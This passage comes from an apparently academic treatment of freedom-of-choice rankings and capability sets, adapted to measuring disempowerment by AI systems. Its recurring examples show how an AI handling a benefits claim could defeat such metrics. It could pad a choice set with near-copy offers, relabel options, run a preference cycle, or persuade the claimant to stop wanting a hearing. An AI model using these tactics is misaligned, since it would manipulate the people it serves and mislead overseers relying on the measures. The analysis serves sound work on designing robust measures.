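The similarity-class rule gives B a score of 1 only because someone judged all settlements to be similar. Suppose the six offers run from 1,000 to 1,015 euros in steps of three, with the best one equal to the settlement in A. Other judgements give other scores:

| Which options count as similar | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All settlements | 3 | 1 |
| All settlements; also the appeal and the lawsuit | 2 | 1 |
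| Settlements within five euros of each other | 3 | 3 |
| Settlements within five euros of each other; also the appeal and the lawsuit | 2 | 3 |
| None | 3 | 6 |

Duplication can therefore count as a loss, a gain or no change without violating the axioms, because they take the judgements of similarity as given. Bossert and colleagues say that these should rest on objective judgement or social norms, not on individuals' opinions. To decide whether two political parties are similar, for example, one could compare their policies on tax, education, the environment and defence. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) likewise describes the similarity in Pattanaik and Xu's rule as defined independently of preferences.

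This works fairly well when the person comparing the options did not supply them. An AI system that handles benefit claims might both draft the six offers and write the descriptions used to compare them, calling one a hardship payment, another a fast payment and a third a final payment. A reader might well find six kinds of option where there is only one. The system could also hide part of the loss by redescribing the baseline. If it presents the appeal and the lawsuit as two forms of review, A scores 2, and the measured loss from moving to B is one class instead of two.

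An outside body could fix the classes in advance, but that may not be enough if the system still supplies the options. If a fixed rule treats payments within five euros of each other as similar, the system can still raise B's score to 6 by making offers six euros apart, which all fall into different classes. A fixed list of remedies would prevent this, but a new remedy would not count until somebody added it. Whoever did so would have to be independent of the system and able to check its descriptions. Another possibility is to infer which differences matter from what people might want. Channel-capacity empowerment raises a related problem, since its value depends on which states of the world the designer treats as different.

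## Weighing options by preferences

Any measure of diversity depends on someone's judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement can be based on preferences. If everyone would take the larger of two settlement offers, the difference between them hardly matters. People disagree about whether a settlement is better than a court hearing, so that difference does matter. But a ranking that uses preferences has to specify whose they are. They could be the claimant's current preferences, those she may have later, or those a reasonable person in her position could have.

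### What she wants now

Economists usually judge a set of options by its indirect utility, which is the value of its best option according to a given preference ordering. The ordering ranks all the options from best to worst and may include ties. If a commuter prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the bicycle, {train} has the same indirect utility as {train, bus, bicycle}, and both rank above {bus, bicycle}. In Sen's example, this rule ranks walking home above hopping home, as he wanted.

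Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, characterised this ranking with a single axiom, which Barberà and colleagues call extension robustness. Under this axiom, if S ≽ T, then S ∼ S ∪ T, so adding a set that is no better leaves freedom unchanged. A complete and transitive ranking satisfies the axiom if and only if it ranks sets by indirect utility for some preference ordering. This is because the axiom makes every set tie with one of its own members, so the order of the single options determines the order of all sets. For example, if {train} ≽ {bus}, then {train, bus} ties with {train}. If {train} ≽ {bicycle} as well, adding the bicycle changes nothing either, so all three options together tie with {train}.

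Counting violates extension robustness, since {train} ties with {bus} but ranks below {train, bus}. Indirect utility has the opposite weakness, because it assigns no value to options the person would not choose. If an AI system closed every route except the one the claimant was going to take, this measure would show no loss.

Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu therefore proposed several rules in 1994 that combine the best option with the number of options. The first compares the best options and uses the count only to break ties. The second compares the counts and uses the best options to break ties. A third ranks one set at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both criteria, and so leaves some pairs unranked. The first rule ranks one excellent option above two mediocre ones, while the second ranks them the other way round, and the characterisation of each rule includes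 an axiom that settles this comparison.

None of these rules handles duplication well. If the claimant prefers to settle, her best option is the same payment in A and B, so the first rule breaks the tie by counting options and ranks B higher, as do the other two rules. If she prefers to go to court, the first rule ranks A higher, the second still ranks B higher, and the third cannot compare them.

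A rule by Dutta and Sen, which Barberà and colleagues also describe, trades off quality against size. It gives one weight to quality, measured as the number of options that the set's best option equals or beats, counting itself, and another weight to the size of the set. Suppose the claimant prefers court to an appeal and an appeal to any settlement. Going to court equals or beats all eight actions in A and B together, while the best settlement equals or beats six. A ranks higher only if the weight on quality is more than one and a half times the weight on size. If the system drafted twelve offers instead of six, the weight on quality would have to be more than four and a half times as large as the weight on size. Whatever the fixed weights, a system can outweigh the loss by adding enough near-copies.

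### What she may want later

A person who does not yet know what she will want has a reason to keep options that she would reject today. Kreps models this in two stages. She first chooses a set, and later, when she knows her preferences, she chooses an option from it. His theorem concerns complete and transitive rankings with two properties. A set must rank at least as high as any of its subsets, and if adding T to S makes no difference, adding T must still make no difference once S has gained further options. A ranking has both properties if and only if it is possible to describe the person as if she had a list of possible future selves, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and judged each set by

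V(S) = the sum over future selves i of pᵢ × (the highest value that self i gives to any option in S).

Kenneth Arrow proposed this sum as a measure of freedom in 1995. Foster illustrates it with a film-goer, Kamala, who is equally likely to be in the mood for dancing or for fighting. One film is worth 5 to her in the first mood and −5 in the second, and another is worth −3 in the first and 3 in the second. Each film alone has an expected value of 0. If she can choose after learning her mood, the pair is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4. A third film worth 0 in both moods adds nothing to the pair, because she would never pick it. POWER, a measure from reinforcement learning, likewise averages the best attainable value over many possible goals.

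Two of the earlier rankings are special cases of the formula. It reduces to indirect utility if only one future self is possible. Foster shows that it reduces to the cardinality ranking if every possible preference ordering is equally likely and each self values an option by the number of options it equals or beats.

Arrow thought that a usable concept of freedom must rank every pair of sets. His formula does, but it needs both probabilities and values, which are hard to distinguish by observing a person's choices. For example, a future self with probability 0.5 who values a court hearing at 10 contributes as much to the sum as one with probability 0.1 who values it at 50. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that tastes cannot be separated from beliefs about future tastes in representations of Kreps's kind, and tries to separate them by letting people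 choose between sets after receiving different information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enrich the objects of choice and so obtain uniqueness results that Kreps could not.

They also allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their options. A claimant who expects to give in to pressure might prefer {appeal, court} to a set that also contains the settlement. Kreps's first condition rules out this preference, and so do most freedom rankings, under which an extra option never makes a set worse.

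### What a reasonable person could want

Jones and Sugden (1982) instead judged a person's options by reference preferences, the preference orderings that a reasonable person might have in her position. Her own ordering need not be among them. An option is significant in a set if at least one of these orderings ranks it strictly above every other option in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. A claimant who would never sue still loses freedom when the court closes if a reasonable person in her position could prefer suing to every other option.

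Sugden later questioned whether this fits Mill's reason for valuing choice. Someone with three options that are hard to compare has to think carefully. If she gains a fourth that is obviously better, she no longer needs to. The new option is significant and improves her set, but the larger set may exercise her faculties less.

Under Foster's effective freedom ranking, S offers at least as much freedom as T if, according to every reference ordering, the best option in S is at least as good as the best option in T. The best option in S may differ from one ordering to another. This ranking is the cautious counterpart of Arrow's formula, suited to cases where nobody knows how likely each future self is. Foster shows that the orderings agree on a comparison exactly when it holds under Arrow's formula for every possible assignment of probabilities.

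Unanimity leaves many pairs unranked. To complete the ranking, Foster adds to each set every option that it effectively includes, meaning that under each reference ordering the set contains something at least as good. He then ranks the sets by the number of options in their enlarged versions. This gives the indirect utility ranking if there is a single reference ordering, and the cardinality ranking if all possible orderings are used, because then no options are added. Barberà and colleagues note that nobody had found axioms that single out this completion.

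Pattanaik and Xu proposed a simpler rule in 1998, which counts the options in a set that at least one reasonable person would consider the best in that set. A set with a single option always scores 1, because that option is the best one there, so a person who can only hop home is again as free as one who can only walk. A second version of the rule avoids this by also excluding any option that every reasonable person would give up for something in the set being compared with it.

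### Essential options and a cycle

In 1996, Clemens Puppe called an option essential if removing it from a set reduces the freedom the set offers. With this definition, one can start from a freedom ranking and work out which options are essential, without first listing any preferences. Under the cardinality ranking, every option is essential. With reference preferences, it is natural to count an option as essential if it is best for some reasonable person.

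Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, use this idea to compare any two sets. They combine S and T, find the options that are essential in the combined set, and rank S at least as high as T if and only if S contains at least as many of them. They assume that every set has an essential option and that an option essential in a large set stays essential in any smaller set that contains it. Given these assumptions, theirs is the only rule that satisfies four further axioms:

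- If nothing in T is essential in the combined set, S ranks higher.
- Two sets tie if swapping their members leaves the pattern of essential options unchanged.
- If S ranks at least as high as T, adding an option to S puts it strictly ahead, provided that every option involved is essential.
- Adding or removing inessential options never affects a comparison.

The last axiom is mainly responsible for keeping information about similarity out of the ranking.

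The rule can produce a cyclic ranking. Puppe and Xu show this with six abstract options, which could be ways of helping someone travel. Let x be a rail pass for the whole country, y, z and w passes for the north, the south and the west, u a bicycle, and v a parking permit. Everyone prefers the national pass to any regional one. Some reasonable people would like the bicycle or the permit most, and each regional pass is somebody's favourite if the national pass is unavailable.

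| Comparison | Essential in the combined set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {y, z, w} and {u, v} | y, z, w, u, v | {y, z, w} wins 3 to 2 |
| {u, v} and {x} | u, v, x | {u, v} wins 2 to 1 |
| {x} and {y, z, w} | x | {x} wins 1 to 0 |

A system that manages someone's travel could exploit this by replacing her national pass with a choice between the bicycle and the permit, and then replacing that choice with the three regional passes. A record of her freedom under this rule would show a gain at each step, but she would end up with passes that everyone considers worse than the one she started with. Barberà and colleagues describe the second of Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 counts as transitive, but these six options produce the same cycle under it. The first count avoids the cycle because it gives each set a fixed score.

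Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive exactly when the essential options in every set are those ranked highest by a single ordering, possibly with ties. So if two options are both essential in some set, adding options can't make only one of them inessential. The travel example breaks this condition because the northern pass and the bicycle are both essential when they are the only options, but adding the national pass makes only the northern pass inessential.

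The ordering need not represent anyone's actual preferences. If reasonable people could rank the options in any way, every option is always essential, as if all were tied, and the rule becomes the cardinality ranking. If each set has exactly one essential option, the rule becomes indirect utility. Reference preferences are most useful between these extremes, when reasonable people agree about some comparisons and disagree about others, but in those cases the rule is often not transitive.

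### Whether people value unchosen options

Whether options have value beyond the best of them depends partly on what people care about. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Turkey and the United States, to compare the health insurance plans of two otherwise identical men. Each man needed a minor operation and four days of recovery. Each plan offered one to three hospitals, rated from 1% to 100% for staff and for comfort. The choice of hospital would not affect the men's health. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and who had the better plan, all things considered.

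In some cases, a participant thought that one plan gave more freedom but that the other had a hospital at least as good as any in the first. These cases are informative because someone who cares only about the best option should never call the freer plan better overall. Participants did so in 48% of these cases, and 85% of those who faced such a case did so at least once. About a third of those who had the opportunity even preferred a freer plan whose best hospital they considered strictly worse.

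Ferreira and colleagues then matched each participant to whichever of 23 ranking rules best fitted their answers, allowing for some random error. For judgements of freedom, 68% of participants fitted rules based mainly on the size of the set, including 38% who fitted the plain cardinality ranking. Only 11% fitted rules based on the best option, and 3% fitted rules based on reference preferences. Judgements of which plan was better overall varied much more. For these, 37% of participants fitted rules based on the best option, 16% fitted rules based on size, and 16% fitted rules based on reference preferences.

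Individual comparisons show how much people judge freedom by the number of options. When a hospital rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort was added to two that scored about 70% and 90%, 55% of participants thought that it increased freedom, but only 25% thought that it improved the plan, and 28% thought that it made the plan worse. Similarity had little effect. 73% said that adding a near-copy of the existing hospitals increased freedom, and 75% said the same about adding a clearly different one. No-choice indifference received less support than these results might suggest. When each man had only one hospital and one hospital was clearly better, 55% said that the men were equally free, while 42% said that the man with the better hospital had more freedom.

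A wish to keep options open cannot fully explain the results, because participants often valued extra hospitals that were worse in both respects than one already on the list. But participants were judging hypothetical plans for other people, and they answered the overall question right after the questions about freedom and quality, which may have drawn their attention to freedom. Ferreira and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which people choosing for themselves valued a menu less than its best item.

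These answers are some evidence that people mean the number of options when they talk about "freedom". They are weaker evidence that counting options is a good way to measure disempowerment, because many of the same people did not think that more freedom made a plan better. Every addition in the survey also left the existing hospitals in place, so the results do not show what people would say if six near-copies replaced a real choice.

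### The five situations by preference

In the claimant's case, reference preferences correct the mistake that counting makes about duplication. Suppose each option in A is some reasonable person's first choice, and everyone prefers more money to less. A then scores 3 on Pattanaik and Xu's first count. B scores 1, because everyone would take the highest offer. Foster's completed count gives A 8 and B 6, because A effectively includes the five smaller offers, while B includes neither the appeal nor the court.

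To apply the other rules, suppose that the kind of outcome she wants is worth 10 to her and any other kind is worth 0, ignoring the difference of a few euros between settlements. The probability that she will turn out to want a settlement is 0.5, a court hearing 0.3 and an appeal 0.2. Reasonable people also assign 10 to the kind of outcome they want and 0 to the others, but they differ over which kind they want.

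| Situation | Indirect utility if she now wants to settle | Indirect utility if she now wants to sue | Arrow's sum over future preferences | Options best for some reasonable person | Puppe and Xu's comparison with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | tie, 3 to 3 |
| B, duplication | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | A wins, 3 to 1 |
| C, unreliability | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | A wins, 3 to 0 |
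| D, steering | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | tie, 3 to 3 |
| E, revocability | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | tie, 3 to 3 |

B's score in the fourth column is harder to raise by relabelling the offers than the number of similarity classes is. Calling one offer a hardship payment or spacing the offers further apart makes no difference if everyone still takes the largest sum. But the system could raise the score by adding real differences between the offers. If one offer pays slightly less but arrives a week sooner, some reasonable person may prefer it, and B's score would then rise to 2.

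Unreliability lowers every figure in the table except those in the fourth column. The count in that column compares options only with others in the same set, and each unreliable action is still the best one available to somebody. Puppe and Xu's rule reflects the loss because it compares the reliable actions with the unreliable ones, and everyone prefers the reliable ones.

Steering has no effect under any of these rules because they all assume that she will choose the best option for herself. One could replace the best option in Arrow's sum with the one she would actually take. She always gets a settlement when she wants one, but she gets anything else she wants only in the 20% of cases in which she ignores the advice, so the sum falls from 10 to 6. However, the sum then reflects what she is likely to get as well as what is open to her.

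A ranking could account for the system's ability to revoke options if it included a probability that the system closes the appeal and the court. Nehring (1999) gives axioms for judging uncertain opportunity sets by their expected indirect utility. With a 20% chance of closure, E would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If it were certain that the system would never use this power, E would be worth the same as A.

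### When the system changes what people want

In D, the woman often settles although she wants a hearing. Suppose instead that months of conversation with the system lead her to want a settlement. Foster treats the chieftain's pressure on Jill as a similar distortion of preferences. Rankings of option sets have more trouble with such a change than with a loss of options, because some of them are based on the preferences that have changed.

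Indirect utility based on present preferences performs worst. If the claimant wants to sue and the system closes off the appeal and the court, her score falls from 10 to 0. If it first persuades her to want a settlement and then closes them off, her score stays at 10. The system ends up with the same control over her case either way, but the measure shows a loss only if it closes off the options before persuading her. One could keep judging by her original preferences, but she might have changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning from the system, correctly, that her case was hopeless.

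Arrow's sum changes more gradually. Before any persuasion, closing the two routes lowers it by 5 points, because there is an even chance that she will want one of them. If the system makes her 90% likely to want to settle, closing them lowers it by only 1 point. Her other options add less to the sum as the system makes her more predictable. Using the earlier probabilities would keep the loss at 5 points, but someone would need to have estimated them before the system began to influence her. Her later choices between sets would be poor evidence of those probabilities because, as Sadowski describes, tastes are hard to separate from beliefs.

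Reference preferences are more robust because they need not include her own. The score falls from 3 to 1 when the routes close, even if what she wants has changed. This protection depends on the choice of reference set. Barberà and colleagues mention that the set could consist of the preferences people in the society actually have, but a system that advises millions of people could change those too. If nobody ranked a hearing first anymore, A would also score 1, and abolishing the appeal and the court would count as no loss. A reference set fixed in advance avoids this, but it excludes preferences that people later acquire for good reasons. Whoever updates the set has to decide which changes of mind to accept, and cannot leave that decision to the system that may have caused them.

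Even a well-chosen reference set captures only the loss of options. Foster notes that nature, the person's mother or the person herself might determine the preference she ends up with, and that this may affect how we judge the process. He deliberately leaves this question out of his ranking. If the system persuades the claimant never to want a hearing but keeps the appeal and the court open, her indirect utility and Arrow's sum are both still 10, and a count based on a fixed reference set is still 3.

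## Impossibility results: which requirements cannot be combined

Counting options, measuring their diversity and weighing them by preferences each led to results that hardly anyone would accept. No formula can meet all the requirements, because some of them contradict one another. Van Hees found such contradictions among conditions on the distance between options. Other contradictions don't involve distance and require only two options that every reasonable person would rank the same way.

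### Jones and Sugden's theorem

Jones and Sugden combined no-choice indifference with their two principles about adding options. Adding a significant option, meaning one that some reasonable person would prefer to all the others, increases freedom, and adding an insignificant option leaves it unchanged.

Suppose there are two settlement offers, one high and one low, and every reasonable person prefers the high one. The proof, which Barberà and colleagues give in general form, then has three steps:

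- Start with the low offer alone and add the high one. The high offer is significant, so {high, low} ≻ {low}.
- By no-choice indifference, {low} ∼ {high}.
- Start with the high offer alone and add the low one. Nobody would prefer the low offer, so {high} ∼ {high, low}.

By transitivity, {high, low} offers more freedom than {high, low}, which is impossible. The proof does not require a complete ranking, so leaving other pairs of sets unranked does not remove the contradiction.

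Jones and Sugden illustrate an insignificant option with a prisoner who learns that the guards will no longer lock his cell at night but will shoot him if he leaves it. He hardly seems freer. Sugden instead came to doubt the principle about significant options, because adding an obviously better option can leave a person less to think about. In his example, a patient is choosing between a painful dental operation and one with side effects, until a third operation with neither drawback makes the decision trivial.

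According to this diagnosis, the principles conflict because people value both having options that suit many possible preferences and having serious decisions to make, and they call both freedom. An AI system that discovered the third operation would give the patient more of the first and less of the second. Anyone who builds a measure of lost power has to decide which of the two it should track.

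### Gustafsson's paradox

Rejecting the principle about significant options avoids this contradiction, but a similar one remains. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, replaces that principle with a weaker one and draws a more radical conclusion. His conditions concern the value that freedom of choice has for its own sake:

- If a rational person could prefer either of two options to the other, having both is better than having only one of them.
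- Adding options that every rational person must rank below one already in the set does not make the set better.
- Adding options never makes a set worse.
- No set with a single option is better than another such set.
- The relation "at least as good" is transitive.

Suppose the benefits office offers to grant the claimant's original claim in full. Rational people could disagree about whether to appeal or sue, but all of them would prefer the grant to either. Adding the appeal and the lawsuit to {grant} makes the set neither better nor worse, so {grant} ∼ {appeal, sue, grant}. That larger set is at least as good as {appeal, sue}, which is better than {appeal}. So {grant} is better than {appeal}, although neither set offers any choice.

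Gustafsson concludes that we should give up the condition that attaches value to having both options, because it is the only one that implies that any set is better than another. If so, freedom of choice is valuable only for what it brings about. The claimant would still lose something if the court closed and she got a worse outcome as a result, but not if she would have settled anyway and the closure had no other effect.

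Jones and Sugden could repeat that the conditions mix two kinds of value, but Gustafsson answers that the contradiction returns when the conditions are applied to overall value, which includes both kinds. Sugden objected that similar reasoning, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, would show that democracy has no intrinsic value. Gustafsson finds that conclusion plausible anyway, and doubts one of the conditions that Arrow's theorem needs.

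Thomas Hurka's view is harder to dismiss. He thinks that even clearly worse options have value, because a person who turns them down is responsible for having done so. Gustafsson replies with the case of an employee who seems to gain nothing when her employer lets her choose any lower salary.

He also has a more general argument, which Cote illustrates with oranges. Someone who has one orange gets two more that are practically identical. She has gained nothing it would be rational to care about. One of the new oranges then rots and the other dries out. She still has three options, but two are now worse, so this cannot have added value either. Having one good orange and two bad ones is therefore no better than having the good one alone.

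In a direct reply, Cote rejects both steps. He argues that someone choosing among nearly identical oranges is still responsible for a tiny difference, and for a larger one once two of the oranges have spoiled. People are responsible for both foolish and sensible choices, and may take pride in avoiding foolish ones. He also points out that the argument requires some preferences to be irrational in themselves, which many economists and philosophers deny, but his reply does not depend on this point.

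His own measure of freedom's intrinsic value shows what this reply would mean in practice:

value of S = (D(S) − 1) × the sum of v(x) over all options x in S.

Here D(S) is the diversity of the set, scaled so that a single option has diversity 1 and an option very different from all the others adds almost 1. The quality v(x), between 0 and 1, is the share of possible circumstances in which having x available would make a person responsible for choosing something else. An option that involves being beaten, for instance, has low quality because the threat of violence often excuses a person for avoiding that option. The formula gives any set with one option a score of 0, and adding an option raises the score as long as some option in the set has positive quality. It therefore avoids the paradox by letting clearly worse options count.

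This is a serious drawback in a measure of lost power. If the claimant's three options in A are very different and each has a quality of 1, she scores (3 − 1) × 3 = 6. Suppose an AI system closes the court but adds three very bad options, all very different from one another and from the rest, with a quality of 0.1 each. Her score rises to (5 − 1) × 2.3 = 9.2. This approach has only limited support in public opinion, since most participants in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues did not think that adding a clearly inferior hospital improved an insurance plan.

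### Two counts that break different conditions

Pattanaik and Xu faced the same conflict in 1998 when they tried to count only the options that matter. They required that an option not add to freedom if every reasonable person would rank it strictly below something already in the set. Together with no-choice indifference and transitivity, this requirement implies, by the argument about the grant, that either extra options sometimes reduce freedom or a real choice is sometimes no better than no choice.

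Their first count is the number of options that are best for some reasonable person. Under this count, adding options can reduce freedom. The claimant scores 3 in A. If the office also offers her the full grant, every reasonable person would choose it, so her score falls to 1, the same as when she has only six near-identical settlements. Cote objects that a valuable new opportunity may make choosing less interesting but cannot make a person less free if she keeps all her old options.

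Their second count also leaves out options that everyone would give up for something in the other set. It ranks A with the grant above A without it. But it ranks the grant alone above an appeal alone, which violates no-choice indifference, and it can produce the cycle that Puppe and Xu found.

### When preferences rank the single options

All these conflicts involve no-choice indifference. If we drop it and rank single options as the person herself would, then valuing choice for its own sake conflicts with respecting her preferences.

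Gravel (1998), in *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, considers preferences over an option together with the set it was chosen from. An example from Amartya Sen shows why the set might matter to someone. One person goes hungry because he has no food, and another because he is fasting. The second seems better off, because he could eat if he wished. Gravel proves that a person's preferences cannot be transitive if they give intrinsic importance to freedom of choice, by favouring larger sets, and are also consistent with an ordering of the options themselves.

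Under a very strict form of consistency, if the claimant is indifferent between appealing and suing, she must also be indifferent between an appeal chosen from any set and a lawsuit chosen from any set. A lawsuit chosen from a large set then ties with an appeal, which ties with a lawsuit chosen from a small set. By transitivity the two lawsuits tie, so the size of the set cannot matter. A looser form of consistency would let her give larger sets a bonus, but she would then sometimes prefer a worse outcome because she had more to choose from.

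Puppe (1995), in *Freedom of choice and rational decisions*, finds a conflict that needs only a very mild preference for freedom. His theorem applies when options can vary continuously in at least two respects, such as the size of a payment and its date, and when the person can compare every pair of options. No transitive ranking of sets then meets all of these conditions:

- It ranks single options as she does.
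- Replacing an option in a set with one she likes at least as much never reduces freedom.
- Every set with two or more options offers more freedom than at least one smaller set contained in it.
- Small changes to the options do not suddenly change how a set compares with others.

To see why, suppose the claimant wants exactly 10 euros for each week she waits. She is then indifferent between 1,000 euros today, 1,005 euros in half a week and 1,010 euros in a week. Consider the pairs that combine today's offer with one delayed offer she likes equally well. All such pairs offer the same freedom, because each delayed offer can replace any other. Each pair also offers more freedom than today's offer alone, because it must offer more than at least one of its two members alone and she is indifferent between them.

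As the delay shrinks from a week to a second, the two offers become almost identical, but the pair's advantage over the single offer stays the same. The advantage disappears only when the delay reaches zero, so the ranking is discontinuous.

Puppe shows that dropping any one of the last three conditions avoids the conflict. Dropping the preference for freedom allows indirect utility. Dropping continuity allows a rule that compares two sets by their best options, then their second-best, and so on, and ranks the larger set higher if there is no other difference. Dropping the condition on replacing options allows a rule that adds the spread of the options to the value of the best one.

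Another way to avoid the impossibility is to let the person's preferences be incomplete. Suppose she regards offers less than five euros apart as incomparable. She ranks S at least as high as T if S contains every option in S and T combined that no other option beats by five euros or more. This ranking satisfies Puppe's conditions with one of the two forms of continuity he considers. But near-copies then count as added freedom again. Adding an offer of 1,012 euros to one of 1,015 euros increases freedom, while adding an offer of 1,000 euros does not. Puppe also proves that incomplete preferences don't help if one requires both forms of continuity and slightly stronger versions of the other conditions, though he finds this second theorem less compelling.

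He explains the main result by arguing that someone who knows exactly what she wants, and will want the same thing when she chooses, has little reason to value choice. If her preferences are incomplete, she may not have made up her mind, and then keeping options open helps her. The theorem does not apply to a fixed, finite list of options, such as the three remedies in A, because continuity is automatic there. It matters once an AI system can adjust the terms of each offer in arbitrarily small steps.

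### Combining preferences as a voting problem

A further difficulty is that reference preferences have to be combined, which Barberà and colleagues describe as a standard problem of social choice. Each reference ordering acts as a voter and ranks the candidates, which are the opportunity sets, by their best options. The result of the vote is the freedom ranking. Dutta and Sen (1996), in *Ranking opportunity sets and arrow impossibility theorems*, use this similarity to find axioms for several rules.

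We can infer a list of voters from a freedom ranking, much as Kreps inferred possible future selves from a ranking of sets. But more than one list may fit the same ranking, so we cannot tell from the ranking alone whose preferences it reflects.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any collection of voters' rankings of at least three candidates into one complete and transitive ranking. Suppose such a rule ranks one candidate strictly above another whenever every voter does, and its ranking of any two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Then one voter is a dictator, meaning that the rule always follows that voter's strict preferences.

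The theorem applies to opportunity sets with a single option, because voters who judge sets by their best options can rank those in any order. If a rule met all the theorem's conditions, one "reasonable person" would decide every comparison between single options on which that person had a strict preference. The theorem does not automatically carry over to all opportunity sets, because these voters cannot rank them in every possible way. For example, none of them could rank {train, bus} above both {train} and {bus}.

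No-choice indifference avoids this result because it makes all single options tie, even when everyone prefers one of them, but Jones and Sugden's theorem then applies. The ranking that requires all reference orderings to agree avoids a dictator by leaving some pairs unranked.

Foster's completed count ranks every pair, but it violates the independence condition. Suppose there are two reference orderings. One puts the court first, then the settlement, then the appeal. The other puts the appeal first, then the court, then the settlement. The court scores 2 because both orderings put it above the settlement, and the appeal scores 1 because only the second ordering does. Now suppose the settlement falls below the appeal in the first ordering and rises above the court in the second. The court then scores 1 and the appeal 2, although each ordering still ranks the court and the appeal as before.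 An AI system could therefore reverse the measured ranking of these two remedies by changing only how people rank the settlement.

Arrow's theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible collection of orderings. If an outside body permanently fixed the reference preferences, the rule would need to handle only one collection, and the theorem in this form would not apply. It would become relevant again if the body needed a general rule for updating the ranking as people's preferences change. Arrow's result can also hold when the possible preferences are restricted. *Consequences, opportunities, and Arrovian impossibility theorems with consequentialist domains* identifies such restrictions, including some under which everyone cares more about outcomes than about the opportunity to choose.

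Arrow's theorem does not apply to his own measure of freedom, because the theorem concerns rules that use only orderings, and his measure uses probabilities and strengths of preference.

### Ways out, and what they cost

Assigning a number to every situation produces a transitive ranking of all pairs of situations. Someone who needs a number for lost power therefore cannot use a partial or cyclic ranking, and has to reject some other condition.

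Without no-choice indifference, a measure can rise even when people lose all choice, provided the outcome imposed on them is good enough. In Arrow's sum, A is worth 10. If an AI system abolished all three remedies and imposed an outcome worth 12 to every future self, the score would rise to 12, although the claimant no longer decided anything. Dropping the axiom may still seem reasonable, since a measure of power need not be a measure of choice. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* notes that writers such as Carter distinguish freedom of choice from freedom, and leaves open whether the two differ.

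Adding up weights on individual options also gives each set a number. Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy that justifies such weights for a society in which options are scarce. Its main conditions are that adding options to a set always increases freedom, and that merely redistributing options among people cannot make everyone freer. But the first condition gives every option a positive weight, so near-copies can again make up for a real loss. If the appeal and the court each have a weight of 5 and every settlement has a weight of 1, A scores 11 and B scores 6. With twelve settlement offers instead of six, B would score 12 and rank above A.

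| Way out | Conflicts it avoids | Cost to someone who needs a number |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a partial ranking | Arrow's theorem, and Puppe's main theorem if preferences over options are also incomplete | There is no single number, and some changes remain unranked. If the court closes but the settlement doubles, reasonable people may disagree about whether the claimant has lost. |
| Drop no-choice indifference | Jones and Sugden's theorem and Gustafsson's paradox | The number mixes the amount of choice with the quality of the options, so imposing a good outcome can raise it. |
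| Drop transitivity | Jones and Sugden's theorem, Gustafsson's paradox and Arrow's theorem | No number can represent a cyclic ranking, and a series of measured gains can end in a loss. |
| Add cardinal information, such as how strongly people prefer each option | Arrow's theorem | Someone has to estimate these strengths and make them comparable, and an AI system may influence the evidence. The other conflicts remain unless another condition goes too. |

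## Capability sets: what a person can actually do and be

The rankings discussed so far start from a list of options, without a method for establishing what belongs on it. For example, a right of appeal is hardly an option for someone who cannot read the form. Amartya Sen's capability approach describes options as ways of living and derives them from a person's resources and circumstances.

### From resources to functionings

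A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being nourished or taking part in politics. A functioning vector lists how much of each functioning a person would achieve in one way of living. A person's capability set contains every vector she could achieve. Sen, as quoted by Foster, describes this set as reflecting a person's "freedom to lead one type of life or another".

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on Sen's notation and write a functioning vector as

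b = f(x; s, c).

Here x stands for the person's resources, such as money, books and information. Her own characteristics, such as eyesight and literacy, make up c, and the conditions of her society, such as its roads and norms, make up s. The function f is a pattern of use, meaning what she does with her resources. She can choose x from the set X of resources within her reach, and f from the set F of patterns open to her. Her capability set is therefore

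Q = all vectors f(x; s, c) with x in X and f in F.

Sen's own version has no separate term for social conditions. Writers on capabilities call c and s conversion factors, because they determine how well someone can turn resources into functionings. To read library books, for example, a woman has to know the language, be able to reach a library, and live where no social norm keeps her out. She cannot choose her conversion factors when she makes a decision, but they can change over time, as when a skill improves with practice or declines with old age.

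*Characterizations of Social Choice Correspondences Based on Equality of Capabilities* (Sakamoto 2017) gives a numerical example with two functionings: travelling to places one wants to go, and conversing with people who use only spoken language. One person, here called Ana, has no disability and can achieve any combination in which travel + conversation is at most her money. Ben has a hearing impairment, so each unit of conversation costs him nine times as much, and travel + 9 × conversation can be at most his money. Carla has a visual impairment, so 9 × travel + conversation can be at most her money.

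Suppose Ana and Ben each have 90 euros. Ana can have 45 units each of travel and conversation. Ben can have 90 units of travel if he gives up conversation, but he can have at most 10 units of conversation, and if he wants equal amounts he gets only 9 of each. A measure based on money would rank them equally, although Ana can achieve everything Ben can and much more.

### Ranking capability sets

Set inclusion ranks Ana above both Ben and Carla, but it cannot rank Ben against Carla because he can travel more and she can converse more. Rules that can compare such sets usually assume that a person who can achieve one vector of functionings can also achieve any vector with lower levels of them. *Ranking opportunity sets in the space of functionings* illustrates this assumption with a person who can cook the same spaghetti dish with more or less care.

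Xu (2002), in *Functioning, capability and the standard of living*, characterises several rankings for sets of this kind that are also convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of any two of their vectors. One rule, which Sakamoto credits to Xu and to later work by Wulf Gaertner and Xu, gives each set the score

the largest value of √(travel × conversation) in the set.

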